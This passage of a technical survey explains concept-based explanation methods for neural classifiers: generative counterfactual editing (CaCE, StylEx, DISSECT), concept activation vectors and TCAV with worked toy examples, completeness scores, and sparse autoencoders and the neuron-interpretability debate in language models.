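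The average for circles is 0.18. The difference of 0.64 makes "square" look like an important reason for a high score, although this classifier ignores shape.

Suppose someone measures the effect of shape by turning every image into a square without changing its colour. Half of the collection is red, so the average output is $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$. Turning every image into a circle also gives 0.5. Painting every image red gives 0.9, and painting every image blue gives 0.1.

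| Concept | Observed difference | Causal concept effect |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64 | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 |
| Red | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |

Photographs are harder to repaint, so Goyal and colleagues edit them with the VAE mentioned earlier, which takes both the class label and the concept as inputs. For the decoder-only estimate, they draw a random code, decode it once with the concept and once without, and compare the classifier's outputs for the two images. For the encoder estimate, they encode a real image, decode the code with the concept flipped, and compare the classifier's outputs for the new image and the original. Because the encoder estimate starts from a real image, it can be used to explain a single prediction or a chosen group, such as the classifier's mistakes.

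They checked both estimates on images they could edit exactly. One set contained the red and green bars described earlier, and another contained photographs of bathrooms and showers, some with an object pasted in. The table shows how often the concept (red, or the pasted object) appeared in each of the two classes.

| Images | Share with the concept | True effect | Decoder-only | Encoder | Observed difference |
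|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Bars | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Bars | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Scenes | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Scenes | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 |
| Scenes | 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.49 |

The decoder-only estimate is always within about 0.05 of the true value. The encoder estimate is much less reliable, and for the most biased scenes it is further from the true value than the plain observed difference is.

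However, these tests favour the VAE, because the class label was the only property correlated with the concept and the VAE received that label as an input. Ordinary photographs contain many correlations that nobody has labelled. Goyal and colleagues compared the VAE with StarGAN, a more realistic face editor, on celebrity faces, where the true effect of blond hair on a gender classifier is unknown. On the most biased training set, the encoder estimate was 0.51 with the VAE and 0.52 with StarGAN. This agreement is encouraging, but both generators could have the same fault.

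Goyal and colleagues also suggest two checks for cases like this. Changing the class label should have a large effect on a good classifier, and changing a meaningless random label should have almost none. On coloured digits, the effect estimated with the VAE was 0.152 for the digit label, out of a possible 0.2, and 0.003 for the random label. Failing either check suggests that the estimates are badly wrong, but they may still be wrong even if both checks pass.

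### Learning units from the classifier's output

CaCE requires someone to choose a concept and label it, so it cannot reveal a reason that nobody thought of. O’Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues, in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* (2020), avoid the labels by training a VAE's code on the output of the classifier. They divide the code into causal units $\alpha$, which should affect the classifier's output $Y$, and other units $\beta$, which should not. Training looks for the decoder $g$ that maximises

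$$I(\alpha; Y) + \lambda\, \mathcal{D}\big(p(g(\alpha,\beta)),\, p(x)\big)$$

The mutual information $I(\alpha;Y)$ measures how much information the causal units carry about the classifier's output for generated images. The term $\mathcal{D}$ measures how closely those images match the data distribution, and in the image experiments it is the usual VAE bound. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms.

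For the coloured shapes, we can treat the classifier's output as the probability that it answers "square". In a balanced set of generated images, the answer has 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing the colour reduces that uncertainty to 0.47 bits, so a causal unit for colour scores 0.53 bits, while a unit for shape alone scores zero.

Mutual information normally measures only association, but here it also measures causal influence, because the model draws all its units independently and nothing else affects them. Observing $\alpha = 2$ in a generated image is therefore equivalent to setting it to 2. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues prove this for their causal model and note that the causal interpretation depends on that model's assumptions.

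They also worked out a simple case in which the data form a round cloud of points and the classifier divides them with a straight boundary. With one causal unit and any positive $\lambda$, the best solution moves points straight across the boundary when $\alpha$ changes and parallel to it when $\beta$ changes. If the classifier instead requires two conditions at once, a small $\lambda$ makes both causal units point in the same direction, the one that changes the output most. A larger $\lambda$ makes them point in different directions, since two units with the same effect cannot represent a round cloud.

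A user first trains the VAE with no causal units, adding ordinary units until the fit to the data stops improving. The user then converts ordinary units into causal ones, one at a time, and raises $\lambda$ after each conversion to restore the fit. This continues until another causal unit adds no influence on the output.

For a classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 8s, this procedure gave one causal unit and seven others. The causal unit opened and closed the loops that distinguish the two digits, while the others changed properties such as thickness and slant without affecting the classifier's output. Four heat-map methods (LIME, DeepSHAP, integrated gradients and L2X) marked relevant pixels in the same images. But the same pixels can show both a loop and a slant, so we cannot tell from a heat map which the classifier uses.

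A second classifier sorted pictures of T-shirts, dresses and coats. The procedure gave two causal units and four others. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues replaced one unit at a time with a random value and measured the classifier's accuracy on the resulting images. Accuracy fell considerably when the unit was causal and barely changed otherwise. The causal units carried 1.03 of a possible 1.10 nats of information about the classifier's output, enough to predict its answer at least 95% of the time.

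This is strong evidence that training separates what the classifier uses from what it ignores, at least for small greyscale images. It doesn't show that people can name what the causal units represent. The objective doesn't reward nameable units, and O'Shaughnessy and colleagues did not test the explanations on users.

### Training a GAN with the classifier

For detailed photographs, the Google team built StylEx on StyleGAN2, whose style channels often control one narrow property each. An ordinary StyleGAN2 trains without the classifier and may never learn to draw the details that the classifier responds to. StylEx therefore includes the classifier $C$ in the training of the generator. An encoder $E$ turns a real image $x$ into a code, and the generator $G$ rebuilds the image from that code and the classifier's output:

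$$x' = G\big(E(x),\, C(x)\big)$$

Training minimises the sum of four losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$$

The adversarial loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the usual contest with a discriminator, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$ is a standard regulariser for StyleGAN2. The reconstruction loss compares $x'$ with $x$ in three ways, using their pixels, a measure of perceptual similarity and their codes. The classifier loss,

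$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(C(x')\,\|\,C(x)\big)$$

penalises a rebuilt image that the classifier scores differently from the original.

A search called AttFind then looks for the style channels that matter. To find reasons for the answer "dog", for example, it works as follows:

1. It starts with images that the classifier does not label "dog".
2. It raises and lowers every channel in every image and records the change in the score for "dog".
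3. It selects the channel and direction with the largest average increase, ignoring channels that raise the score in both directions.
4. It sets aside the images on which that change had a large effect and repeats the search on the rest.

Setting images aside helps the search find reasons that apply to different images. To explain a single photograph, a user can rank the selected channels by their effect on that photograph, or change them one after another until the classifier's prediction flips.

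The team tested StylEx on classifiers of faces, animals, leaves and retinal scans, all at least 95% accurate, and compared it with two baselines. The first also used AttFind, but with a StyleGAN2 trained without the classifier. The second was the StyleSpace method of Wu and colleagues, which selects the channels whose values differ most between the two labels.

In a user study, participants saw two animations of one channel's effect and had to decide which of two other animations showed the same channel. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The table also shows how often changing up to ten channels flipped the classifier's answer across 1,000 images.

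| Classifier | Users correct, StyleSpace | Users correct, StylEx | Flipped, StyleSpace | Flipped, no classifier in training | Flipped, StylEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 78% | 96% | 14.3% | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Perceived age | 85% | 98% | 16.9% | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Cats and dogs | 65% | 93% | 1.0% | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Healthy and sick leaves | 91% | 92% | 14.6% | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Wild cat species | not tested | not tested | 11.8% | 18.9% | 66.7% |
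| Retinal disease | not tested | not tested | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

For faces, the search accounts for nearly all of the improvement, and training the generator with the classifier adds less than one percentage point. For leaves and retinas, training with the classifier makes a large difference. Without it, the retinal generator produced only healthy eyes, so no change to the latent code could produce a diseased one. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that changing ten channels rarely flipped the classifier's decision, although changing 40 flipped it for 94% of the images.

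Naming a change is harder than recognising it twice, so the team also asked other participants to describe each change in one to four words. Everyone used the word "glasses" for the top channel of the age classifier. All the descriptions of a channel shared a word for all but one of the StylEx channels, but for fewer than half of the StyleSpace channels. This is better evidence of concepts that people can name than most work on latent codes offers, though it covers only faces, cats and dogs, which the team chose because they are familiar to everyone.

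Chen, Covert and Lee (2022) list practical limits in their lecture slides, *Concept-based explanations*. GANs are hard to train, and a person still has to inspect the channels to see whether each one controls a single property. They add that this is not guaranteed and works best for faces.

### Finding several reasons at once

StylEx has no training loss that keeps its channels distinct from one another. Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *DISSECT*, add one. Their generator takes an image $x$, the number $k$ of a concept and a target score $t$, and produces an edited image $\bar x$ that should make the classifier $f$ output $t$. Raising $t$ in steps from 0 to 1 gives a concept traversal, a series of images that the classifier scores higher and higher. Training solves

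$$\min_{G,R}\,\max_{D}\;\; \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_f + \lambda_3\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}}\big) + \lambda_4 \mathcal{L}_R$$

The GAN loss keeps the images realistic, and $\mathcal{L}_f$ penalises any gap between $f(\bar x)$ and the target. The next two terms preserve the rest of the image. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ trains the generator to return the same image when the target equals the classifier's current score. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}}$ trains it to recover the original from an edited image when the target is set back to its old value.

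The new part is $R$, a network called the disentangler, which takes an image before and after an edit and predicts which concept number produced the change. The generator and the disentangler are both trained to make this prediction correct, so each number has to produce a recognisable change. Without the loss for this prediction, $\mathcal{L}_R$, all the traversals could make the same change and still satisfy the other losses.

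Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested this on a classifier of coloured 3D shapes that outputs "correct" if the object is red or the floor is cyan. DISSECT found both conditions, with one traversal for each. An earlier method, Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration (EPE), produces only one traversal and found one condition. A version of EPE modified to produce two traversals found the same condition with both.

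They also trained a deliberately biased smile classifier on photographs in which every smiling person had blond hair or a fringe and nobody else had either. One DISSECT traversal mainly turned hair blond and the other mainly added a fringe, while modified EPE again repeated a single change.

The third dataset, SynthDerm, contains more than 2,600 drawings of skin lesions. A lesion counts as melanoma if it is large, asymmetrical, jagged or unevenly coloured, but surgical markings also appear more often on melanoma images. The traversals showed that the classifier responded to asymmetry, jagged borders and uneven colour, but also to the markings.

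The next table gives the classifier's accuracy on the edited images, where high accuracy means the edits had the intended effect. It also shows how often a separately trained network identified which traversal had changed an image. CSVAE is a VAE that uses labels to set aside part of its code.

| Images | Method | Accuracy on edited images | Traversals detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D shapes | Modified β-TCVAE | 50.0% | 100% |
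| 3D shapes | Modified EPE | 99.7% | 30.3% |
| 3D shapes | DISSECT | 98.7% | 100% |
| Skin lesions | CSVAE | 86.7% | 0% |
| Skin lesions | Modified EPE | 95.3% | 0.7% |
| Skin lesions | DISSECT | 97.8% | 74.6% |
| Faces | CSVAE | 50.2% | 0% |
| Faces | Modified EPE | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Faces | DISSECT | 99.2% | 96.1% |

The β-TCVAE's traversals are perfectly distinct but leave the classifier at chance, so distinct units are not enough for an explanation. DISSECT does well on both measures. However, the detection test closely resembles the task that DISSECT trains its disentangler on, which gives DISSECT an advantage. On skin lesions, its images were somewhat less realistic than those of both versions of EPE and less stable when the input contained a little noise, although the paper describes DISSECT as consistently best in all categories.

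The examples in which DISSECT recovered known reasons are more persuasive than the scores, but the researchers had planted those reasons and knew what to look for. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss some of a classifier's biases and find concepts without a clear meaning. They did not test the traversals on people but suggest doing so as a next step.

### Step-by-step edits and surrogate classifiers

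*VAE-CE* (Poels and Menkovski, 2021) explains why an image belongs to one class and not another by turning it into a typical example of the other class, one concept at a time. A separate network, trained on pairs of images, checks whether exactly one concept changed at each step. On drawings made of lines, the steps came closer to the ideal sequence than those of other VAEs. But VAE-CE explains only its own built-in classifier. That classifier was 98.0% accurate on handwritten digits, compared with 99.1% for the same design without the extra training. The computation needed to find the best order of steps triples with each additional latent unit.

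*SurroCBM* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trains one VAE to explain several classifiers of the same images. A mask selects the few latent units that matter for each classifier, and a small decision tree predicts the classifier's output from them. On images of three-digit numbers, the trees matched the first-digit classifier 93.6% of the time, but the digit-sum classifier only 51.6%. Further training on images generated by the VAE raised these figures to 96.0% and 73.2%. The trees are easy to read, but they are substitutes for the classifiers, and the tree for the digit sum still disagrees with its classifier in more than a quarter of cases.

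### Medical images

These methods are attractive in medicine because a classifier may rely on details that nobody has listed. The StylEx team explained a classifier for diabetic macular oedema, a swelling of the retina. They report that the strongest channels matched disease indicators described in earlier literature, but they did not ask clinicians to review the edited scans. The flip rate of 100% shows that the edits reliably change the classifier's answer, but it does not show that an eye doctor would recognise the disease in them.

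There is some evidence that gradual edits help experts. Ghandeharioun and colleagues describe earlier work by Cai and colleagues, in which pathologists worked through possibilities faster when they could gradually change the strength of a concept than when they had only example images. Exaggerating a concept also helped them think more systematically about the features that matter for a diagnosis. These findings support gradual edits as a format for explanations, but a specialist still has to judge whether a particular edit is medically correct and whether it shows a real sign of disease or an accident of the training data, such as a surgical marking.

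The StylEx team also notes that its results all show what the classifier has learned, which may be a bias. If an edit raises the score for "sick", that doesn't imply that a real leaf or eye with the edited feature is more likely to be diseased.

### Objections and replies

The edited image may reflect the generator's biases rather than the classifier's. For example, testing the classifier with the retinal GAN that generated only healthy eyes would have shown no effect for any channel, although the classifier did respond to signs of disease. Training the generator with the classifier solves this problem but can create the opposite one, because training then rewards any pattern that changes the score, including patterns too faint for people to notice. The discriminator discourages unrealistic patterns, and the user study suggests that the main StylEx channels are visible and coherent. The change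 in score is real for the two images given to the classifier, but the name a person gives to the difference between them is uncertain, so it makes sense to test the names on people who don't know the scores.

Reconstructing an image can also change the classifier's prediction, even without an edit. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a score of 0.9, its unedited reconstruction 0.7 and the edited version 0.6. The score falls by 0.3 between the photograph and the edited version, but the edit caused only 0.1 of that drop. This may be why Goyal and colleagues' encoder estimate did much worse than their decoder-only estimate on bars and scenes, since only the encoder estimate compares a real image with a generated one. They don't investigate the cause, and the two estimates were almost equal on coloured digits.

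Comparing the edited image with the unedited reconstruction answers this objection. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues report the classifier's accuracy on both original and reconstructed images, which shows how much accuracy is lost through reconstruction alone. The classifier loss in StylEx reduces this gap during training. Neither measure guarantees a good reconstruction of a particular image, so a user should check the classifier's score for each reconstruction before relying on an edit of it.

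Correlated properties are a more serious difficulty. In the earlier example of a VAE trained on the coloured shapes with labels for shape only, changing the label from "square" to "circle" also changes the colour. For the common combinations, this lowers the classifier's output by 0.8, and for the rare ones it raises it by 0.8. The estimated effect of "square" is

$$0.9 \times 0.8 - 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.64$$

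which is exactly the observed difference that the intervention was supposed to correct.

The method of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues can run into the same problem without any labels. Here, the entangled code from earlier has a causal unit for colour and another unit for the "match" between colour and shape. This code carries as much information about the output as the disentangled code, and it fits the collection better. But changing its causal unit turns a red square into a blue circle, so a person who sees the change could easily conclude that the classifier recognises shapes.

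Changing the other unit, the match unit, can correct the mistake, because it turns a red square into a red circle while the classifier's output stays at 0.9. Units that have no effect on the output are therefore worth examining too. Labels for both properties, or the paired images described earlier, would also help the VAE separate the properties. The disentangler in DISSECT is less useful here, because it requires the traversals to differ from one another but allows each traversal to change two properties together.

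Newer generators still have this difficulty. One can edit an image with a diffusion model instead of changing a VAE or GAN unit, and compare the classifier's scores before and after the edit. But in the 2026 experiments of Xu and colleagues, single features often altered the area outside the object they were meant to edit. If the classifier uses the background, its response to that side effect would be mistaken for a response to the intended edit. If the object's outline is known, one can restore the original background and score the image again.

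Finally, a generator trained to produce natural images cannot show how a classifier responds to unnatural ones. Suppose the classifier of coloured shapes also gives every green shape a score of 0.9. The collection contains no green shapes, so a faithful generator never produces one, and no traversal reveals the rule. Traversals also miss faint noise patterns that fool a classifier but do not occur in ordinary photographs.

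O'Shaughnessy and colleagues deliberately restrict their explanations to natural images. It wouldn't help a rejected loan applicant to hear that a negative number of late payments would have changed the decision. Yeh and colleagues also warn that evaluating concepts by masking them out can produce inputs unlike any real data. These are good reasons to stay close to the data when explaining ordinary decisions, but not when testing whether a classifier is secure against deliberate attacks.

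The restriction also limits what the method can reveal about ordinary properties. If every square in the collection were red and every circle blue, a generator that followed the data perfectly could not produce a blue square, so its images could not show whether the classifier uses shape or colour. Training the generator on other data, which O'Shaughnessy and colleagues allow, could supply the missing combinations. The explanation would then describe how the classifier behaves on that other data.

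## Concept vectors in general networks

When nobody can change one property of an image without changing another, it may be easier to look inside the classifier than to edit the image. Yeh and colleagues contrasted this approach with meaningful latent codes. Finding and testing a concept vector requires example inputs and access to the network's activations and gradients, but no generator.

### Concept activation vectors and TCAV

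Suppose someone wants to know whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras. As in the earlier search for an age direction, they fit a linear boundary, here between the activations $f^{[\ell]}(x)$ at layer $\ell$ for pictures with stripes and for pictures without:

$$c = \arg\min_{c'}\,\min_b \sum_{j=1}^{n} L\big(y_j,\; f^{[\ell]}(x_j)\cdot c' + b\big)$$

Here $y_j$ is 1 if picture $j$ shows the concept and 0 if it does not, $b$ shifts the boundary, and $L$ is a loss that penalises wrong answers. The vector $c$ is perpendicular to the boundary and points towards the "striped" side. Been Kim, who co-wrote the 2022 chapter, and her colleagues introduced this vector in 2018 as the concept activation vector (CAV).

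The vector alone shows only that the layer contains information about stripes. To find out whether the zebra score responds to that information, Kim and her colleagues defined the TCAV score, the share of zebra pictures for which a tiny step along $c$ would raise the score:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{c,k,\ell} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}_k|}\,\left|\left\{x \in \mathcal{X}_k : \frac{\partial f_k(x)}{\partial f^{[\ell]}(x)}\cdot c > 0\right\}\right|$$

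$\mathcal{X}_k$ is the set of training examples of class $k$, and $f_k$ is the network's score for that class. If the step raises the score for 80 of 100 zebra pictures, the TCAV score is 0.8. Even a meaningless direction gets some score, so researchers also fit vectors to randomly chosen examples and count a concept as relevant only if its TCAV score differs significantly from the scores of those random vectors. They can also fit a vector between two related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, to see which matters more.

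Yeh and colleagues describe an early test by Kim and her colleagues in which it was roughly known whether each model relied on the object in an image or on its caption. The images showed objects such as cabs and cucumbers, with the object's name as a caption at the bottom. Kim and her colleagues varied the noise in the images and captions to produce some models that relied on the object and others that relied on the caption. They checked which one each model used by showing it only the object or only the caption.

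Fifty people on Amazon Mechanical Turk then judged whether each of two models relied on the caption or the rest of the image. With saliency maps, a type of heat map, only 52% answered correctly, about the same as guessing. With TCAV scores, almost everyone did. This is a poor result for saliency maps, because a caption has a fixed place in the image, which should suit a heat map. However, the test was easy for TCAV, because the researchers already knew the two possible reasons and had examples of each.

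### A "square" vector that contains colour

The classifier of coloured shapes shows what can happen when two concepts are correlated. Suppose one of its layers has two activations, one that is +1 for red and −1 for blue, and another that is +1 for squares and −1 for circles. The later layers don't use shape and compute the score as $0.5 + 0.4 \times \text{colour}$, which gives the usual 0.9 for red and 0.1 for blue.

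A quick way to get a concept vector is to subtract the circles' average activations from the squares'. Since 90% of the squares are red, their average is (0.8, 1), and the average for circles is (−0.8, −1). The difference is (1.6, 2), or (0.62, 0.78) when scaled to length 1. This "square" vector is therefore partly a colour vector. A step of length 1 along it raises the classifier's score by $0.4 \times 0.62 = 0.25$ for every image, so the TCAV score is 1, the highest possible, even though the causal concept effect of shape on this classifier is zero.

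Comparing the result with random vectors does not reveal the error. Because the slope is the same for every image, each random vector scores either 0 or 1, and about half score 1. Refitting the "square" vector to new large samples gives a score of 1 every time, so it looks significantly different from the random vectors.

The error comes from how the vector is fitted, as the table shows. The middle row uses linear regression with a small penalty on large weights (0.1 times their squared length), a common precaution against overfitting.

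| Method for the "square" vector | Direction (colour, shape) | Rise in score per step | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | (0.62, 0.78) | 0.25 | 1 |
| Regression with a small penalty | (0.17, 0.99) | 0.07 | 1 |
| Linear separator with the widest margin | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |

The widest-margin separator avoids the error because shape separates the two groups perfectly and colour does not help. But the small penalty is enough to give the vector some colour component again, and increasing the penalty moves the vector towards the difference of averages. TCAV counts how often the slope is positive and ignores how steep it is, so even a slight colour component produces a score of 1. A score of 0 is also ambiguous, because the concept could lower the class score or have no effect. Reporting the slopes with the TCAV score would help with both problems.

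Choosing balanced examples also helps. If the person picks as many blue squares as red ones, and likewise for circles, the difference of averages is exactly (0, 1). This is easy when the person knows which property is causing the confusion, but with photographs they often don't.

Another remedy is to consider several concepts together. Yeh and colleagues describe the interpretable concept basis, which works on the last hidden layer, where a class score is a weighted sum of activations. It approximates the weights $w_k$ of class $k$ by a combination of a few concept vectors:

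$$w_k \approx \alpha_{k1}c_1 + \dots + \alpha_{km}c_m, \qquad \alpha_{kj} \ge 0$$

In the example, $w_k$ is (0.4, 0). If we use differences of averages for both concepts, "red" is (0.78, 0.62) and "square" is (0.62, 0.78). The best approximation gives "red" a weight of 0.31 and "square" a weight of 0, which correctly identifies colour even though both vectors are impure. Without "red" among the concepts, however, "square" would receive a weight of 0.25.

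### Whether the concepts are sufficient

A concept with a high TCAV score may not be the main reason for a prediction, because the most important concept may be missing from the list of tested concepts. Yeh and colleagues therefore propose a completeness score, which measures how much of the network's accuracy would remain if the later layers had access only to the concepts.

Let $\phi(x)$ be the activations at the chosen layer and $h$ the rest of the network, so that $f(x) = h(\phi(x))$. The concept scores $v_c(x)$ are the products of $\phi(x)$ with each concept vector. A separate network $g$ tries to turn these scores back into useful activations. If $a_r$ is the accuracy of random guessing, the completeness of the concepts is

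$$\eta_f = \frac{\sup_g\, P\big[y = \arg\max_{y'} h_{y'}(g(v_c(x)))\big] - a_r}{P\big[y = \arg\max_{y'} f_{y'}(x)\big] - a_r}$$

A score of 1 means the concepts allow the same accuracy as the full activations, and 0 means they are no better than guessing. If the score is low, users can label more concepts and try again.

The completeness score can depend on having all the concepts at once. Suppose a lamp is on when an odd number of three switches are up, and each switch is independently up half the time. With a concept for each switch, the score is 1. Without the concept for the third switch, the score is 0, because knowing the positions of the other two doesn't help predict whether the lamp is on, even though each affects the lamp as much as the third.

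A concept that the network doesn't use can also score high, because the formula measures accuracy against the true label $y$ rather than against the network's own predictions. The classifier of coloured shapes recognises squares with 90% accuracy, and guessing gives 50%. With the pure shape vector, $g$ can supply the activations of a red image for every square and those of a blue image for every circle. The later layers then classify every image correctly, so the completeness of shape is $(1 - 0.5)/(0.9 - 0.5) = 1.25$, while that of colour, the only property the classifier uses, is 1.

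Replacing the true labels with the classifier's predictions corrects this. Shape then scores 0.8 and colour 1. However, the impure vector (0.62, 0.78) also scores 1, because its product with the activations differs for each of the four kinds of image and so reveals the colour. The same leakage can occur in a concept bottleneck.

### Discovering concepts by clustering and factorising

All these methods require someone to think of a concept and find examples of it. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues, 2019) instead cuts pictures of one class into segments, groups segments with similar activations, and computes a TCAV score for each group. A person then looks at the segments in each group and decides what they have in common.

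In *CRAFT* (2023), Fel, Picard and colleagues replace the groups with a factorisation, so that one piece of an image can show several concepts. They put the activations of many image crops in a matrix $A$, with one row per crop, and look for two smaller matrices such that

$$A \approx U W^{\top}, \qquad U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept vector, and each row of $U$ gives the amount of each concept in one crop. Because no entry is negative, concepts can only add to one another, which makes them easier to interpret as parts. People name a concept by looking at the crops with the largest amounts of it. CRAFT can repeat the factorisation at an earlier layer to divide a broad concept into narrower ones. It measures a concept's importance by varying the amounts in $U$ and recomputing the network's output.

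Factorisation avoids the labels but not the correlations. Suppose a layer has four activations, for red, blue, square and circle, each either 0 or 1. A red square is then (1, 0, 1, 0). If we ask for two concepts, the best factorisation of the whole collection consists of "red square" and "blue circle", which together account for 95% of the squared activations. It describes a blue square as half of one and half of the other. Someone shown examples of the first concept could reasonably name it "square", "red" or both. Asking for more concepts might separate them, but the user has no obvious way of knowing how many to ask for. (Whether the data determine such concepts at all depends on assumptions like those discussed earlier for latent codes.)

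### Sparse autoencoders on language models

Language models deal with far more concepts than anyone could label, and for several years researchers believed that their neurons (single activations) responded to too many unrelated things to be named. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* (2023) gives an example from an image model, a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

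The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern across several of them. For example, two neurons could represent "dog" as (0.5, 0), "heart" as (0.5, 0.5) and "apple" as (1, 0.5). The network would then occasionally confuse concepts, because "dog" and "heart" together add up to "apple". Superposition works well only if few concepts are present at once, so researchers tried to recover the concepts with sparse autoencoders, the networks described earlier that rewrite activations as a combination of a few directions from a long list.

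By 2024, autoencoders could find concept vectors in large models. *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts* (Lee, 2024) describes features in Claude 3 Sonnet for immunology, coding errors and the Golden Gate Bridge. When Anthropic added the bridge's vector to the model's internal representation of every word, the chatbot talked about the bridge whatever it was asked. A few weeks later, Willison noted that OpenAI had decomposed GPT-4 into 16 million patterns. The company claimed only that these patterns were often interpretable. Researchers still train these autoencoders, and the website Neuronpedia lists some for recent open models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5.

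Sparsity does not always favour the concepts that people use. An autoencoder with four features for the two activations of the coloured shapes could learn "red", "blue", "square" and "circle" and use two of them for each image. It could instead learn one feature for each combination, such as "red square", and use only one for each image. Both solutions reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the second is sparser, and none of its features represents colour alone.

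Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that autoencoders trained on the same data with different random seeds learn different sets of features. A feature that a user names in one set may therefore have no counterpart in another, although both sets describe the same model equally well.

Korznikov and colleagues (2026) compared trained autoencoders with baselines whose feature directions or activation patterns were fixed at random values. The baselines did about as well on standard tests, including tests of whether people or models can interpret the features. A good score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that training has found the network's own concepts. Trained features can still be meaningful, since steering with the bridge feature clearly had the expected effect.

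Some concepts may not fit a single direction. *The world inside neural networks*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes evidence that networks arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, and years in history along smooth curves. A single vector can point towards Monday but can't represent the whole weekly cycle. VAEs have a similar problem representing angles.

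### How much causal evidence a claim needs

Researchers often describe a vector or feature as what a network "uses" to do something. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that such claims frequently go beyond the evidence. They distinguish three levels of evidence, taken from Pearl, and illustrate them with a language model that refuses harmful requests:

- Association. Certain activations predict whether the model will refuse. This shows that refusal is decodable from the layer, not that the layer produces it.
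- Intervention. Replacing the activations with other values changes how often the model refuses. This shows that the layer affects refusal under the tested conditions, not that it contains the only mechanism or that the effect extends to new kinds of prompt.
- Counterfactual. For one particular harmful prompt that the model answered, a certain change to the activations would have made it refuse. This is a claim about that case and does not automatically apply to others.

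By this standard, a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs activations well provides only associational evidence, as does a written description that correctly predicts when a feature will be active. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues point out that automatic interpretability scores can be high even for random structure. Experiments that switch off a group of components provide interventional evidence, but they do not show that the group would matter under other conditions or that no other group could have the same effect.

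The coloured shapes fit this scheme well. A separator can decode the shape perfectly from the layer with two activations, although the later layers do not use it. The TCAV result for the vector (0.62, 0.78) shows more than decodability, because moving the activations along this vector would raise the score. The intervention is sound, and the only mistake is calling the vector "square". Interventions alone therefore cannot establish what a vector means.

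Madsen and colleagues criticize probes and sparse features on similar grounds and present their own model, Steerling-8B, as the alternative. *Position* does not reject post-hoc methods but recommends that researchers state which quantity they measure, which interventions their claim covers, and which other explanations would fit the same results. For instance, if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, even a method with an identifiability guarantee will recover only a mixture of the two.

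Whether all this is necessary when a method works depends on what the method is used for. Steering vectors can make models refuse, and concepts extracted from a chess program have helped grandmasters improve. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues acknowledge these successes, but they also cite cases in which a probe predicted a property accurately while steering along the same direction did not reliably change the model's behaviour. It is enough for a chess lesson that the student plays better, but past success gives less assurance that a model will refuse under new conditions.

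### The dispute over single neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, questions whether researchers need to search for directions at all. He proposes as a working hypothesis that most neurons in large networks already have one main function. He co-wrote some of the earlier work that established the opposite view.

The neuron for cats and cars is his main example. He now thinks it detects V shapes, which appear in cats' pointed faces and in the fronts of cars seen at an angle. He claims that the older model containing this neuron was hard to interpret mostly because of its architecture. He found that after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

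For language models, he counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a "pole". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles mainly do one thing, often along with minor extensions of it. About 7% do two related things, and he cannot yet explain the other 2–4%. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he also examined a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, an early language model, and judged that about 70% had one main meaning. In 2023, his project at OpenAI counted only 1.7% of that model's neurons as interpretable.

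The difference between 1.7% and 90% partly reflects a change in what the researchers counted. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who considers the essay a meaningful contribution, says the two percentages are not directly comparable. Even the two figures for GPT-2 XL come from different tools and different definitions of success. Cammarata says his numbers depend on thresholds, such as how many weak activations to include. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so someone could count this as one job or three.

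He explains most such mixtures as "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually extends its role during training. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but a person who sees only the first and last would probably call them unrelated. Knowing why the neuron came to combine them is little help to a user who wants a name that predicts when it will be active.

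Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thought that the essay defined a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still looked polysemantic. Hindustan Times also reports his concern that understanding part of what a neuron does cannot guarantee a complete picture. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might have a quite different role when another neuron is also active.

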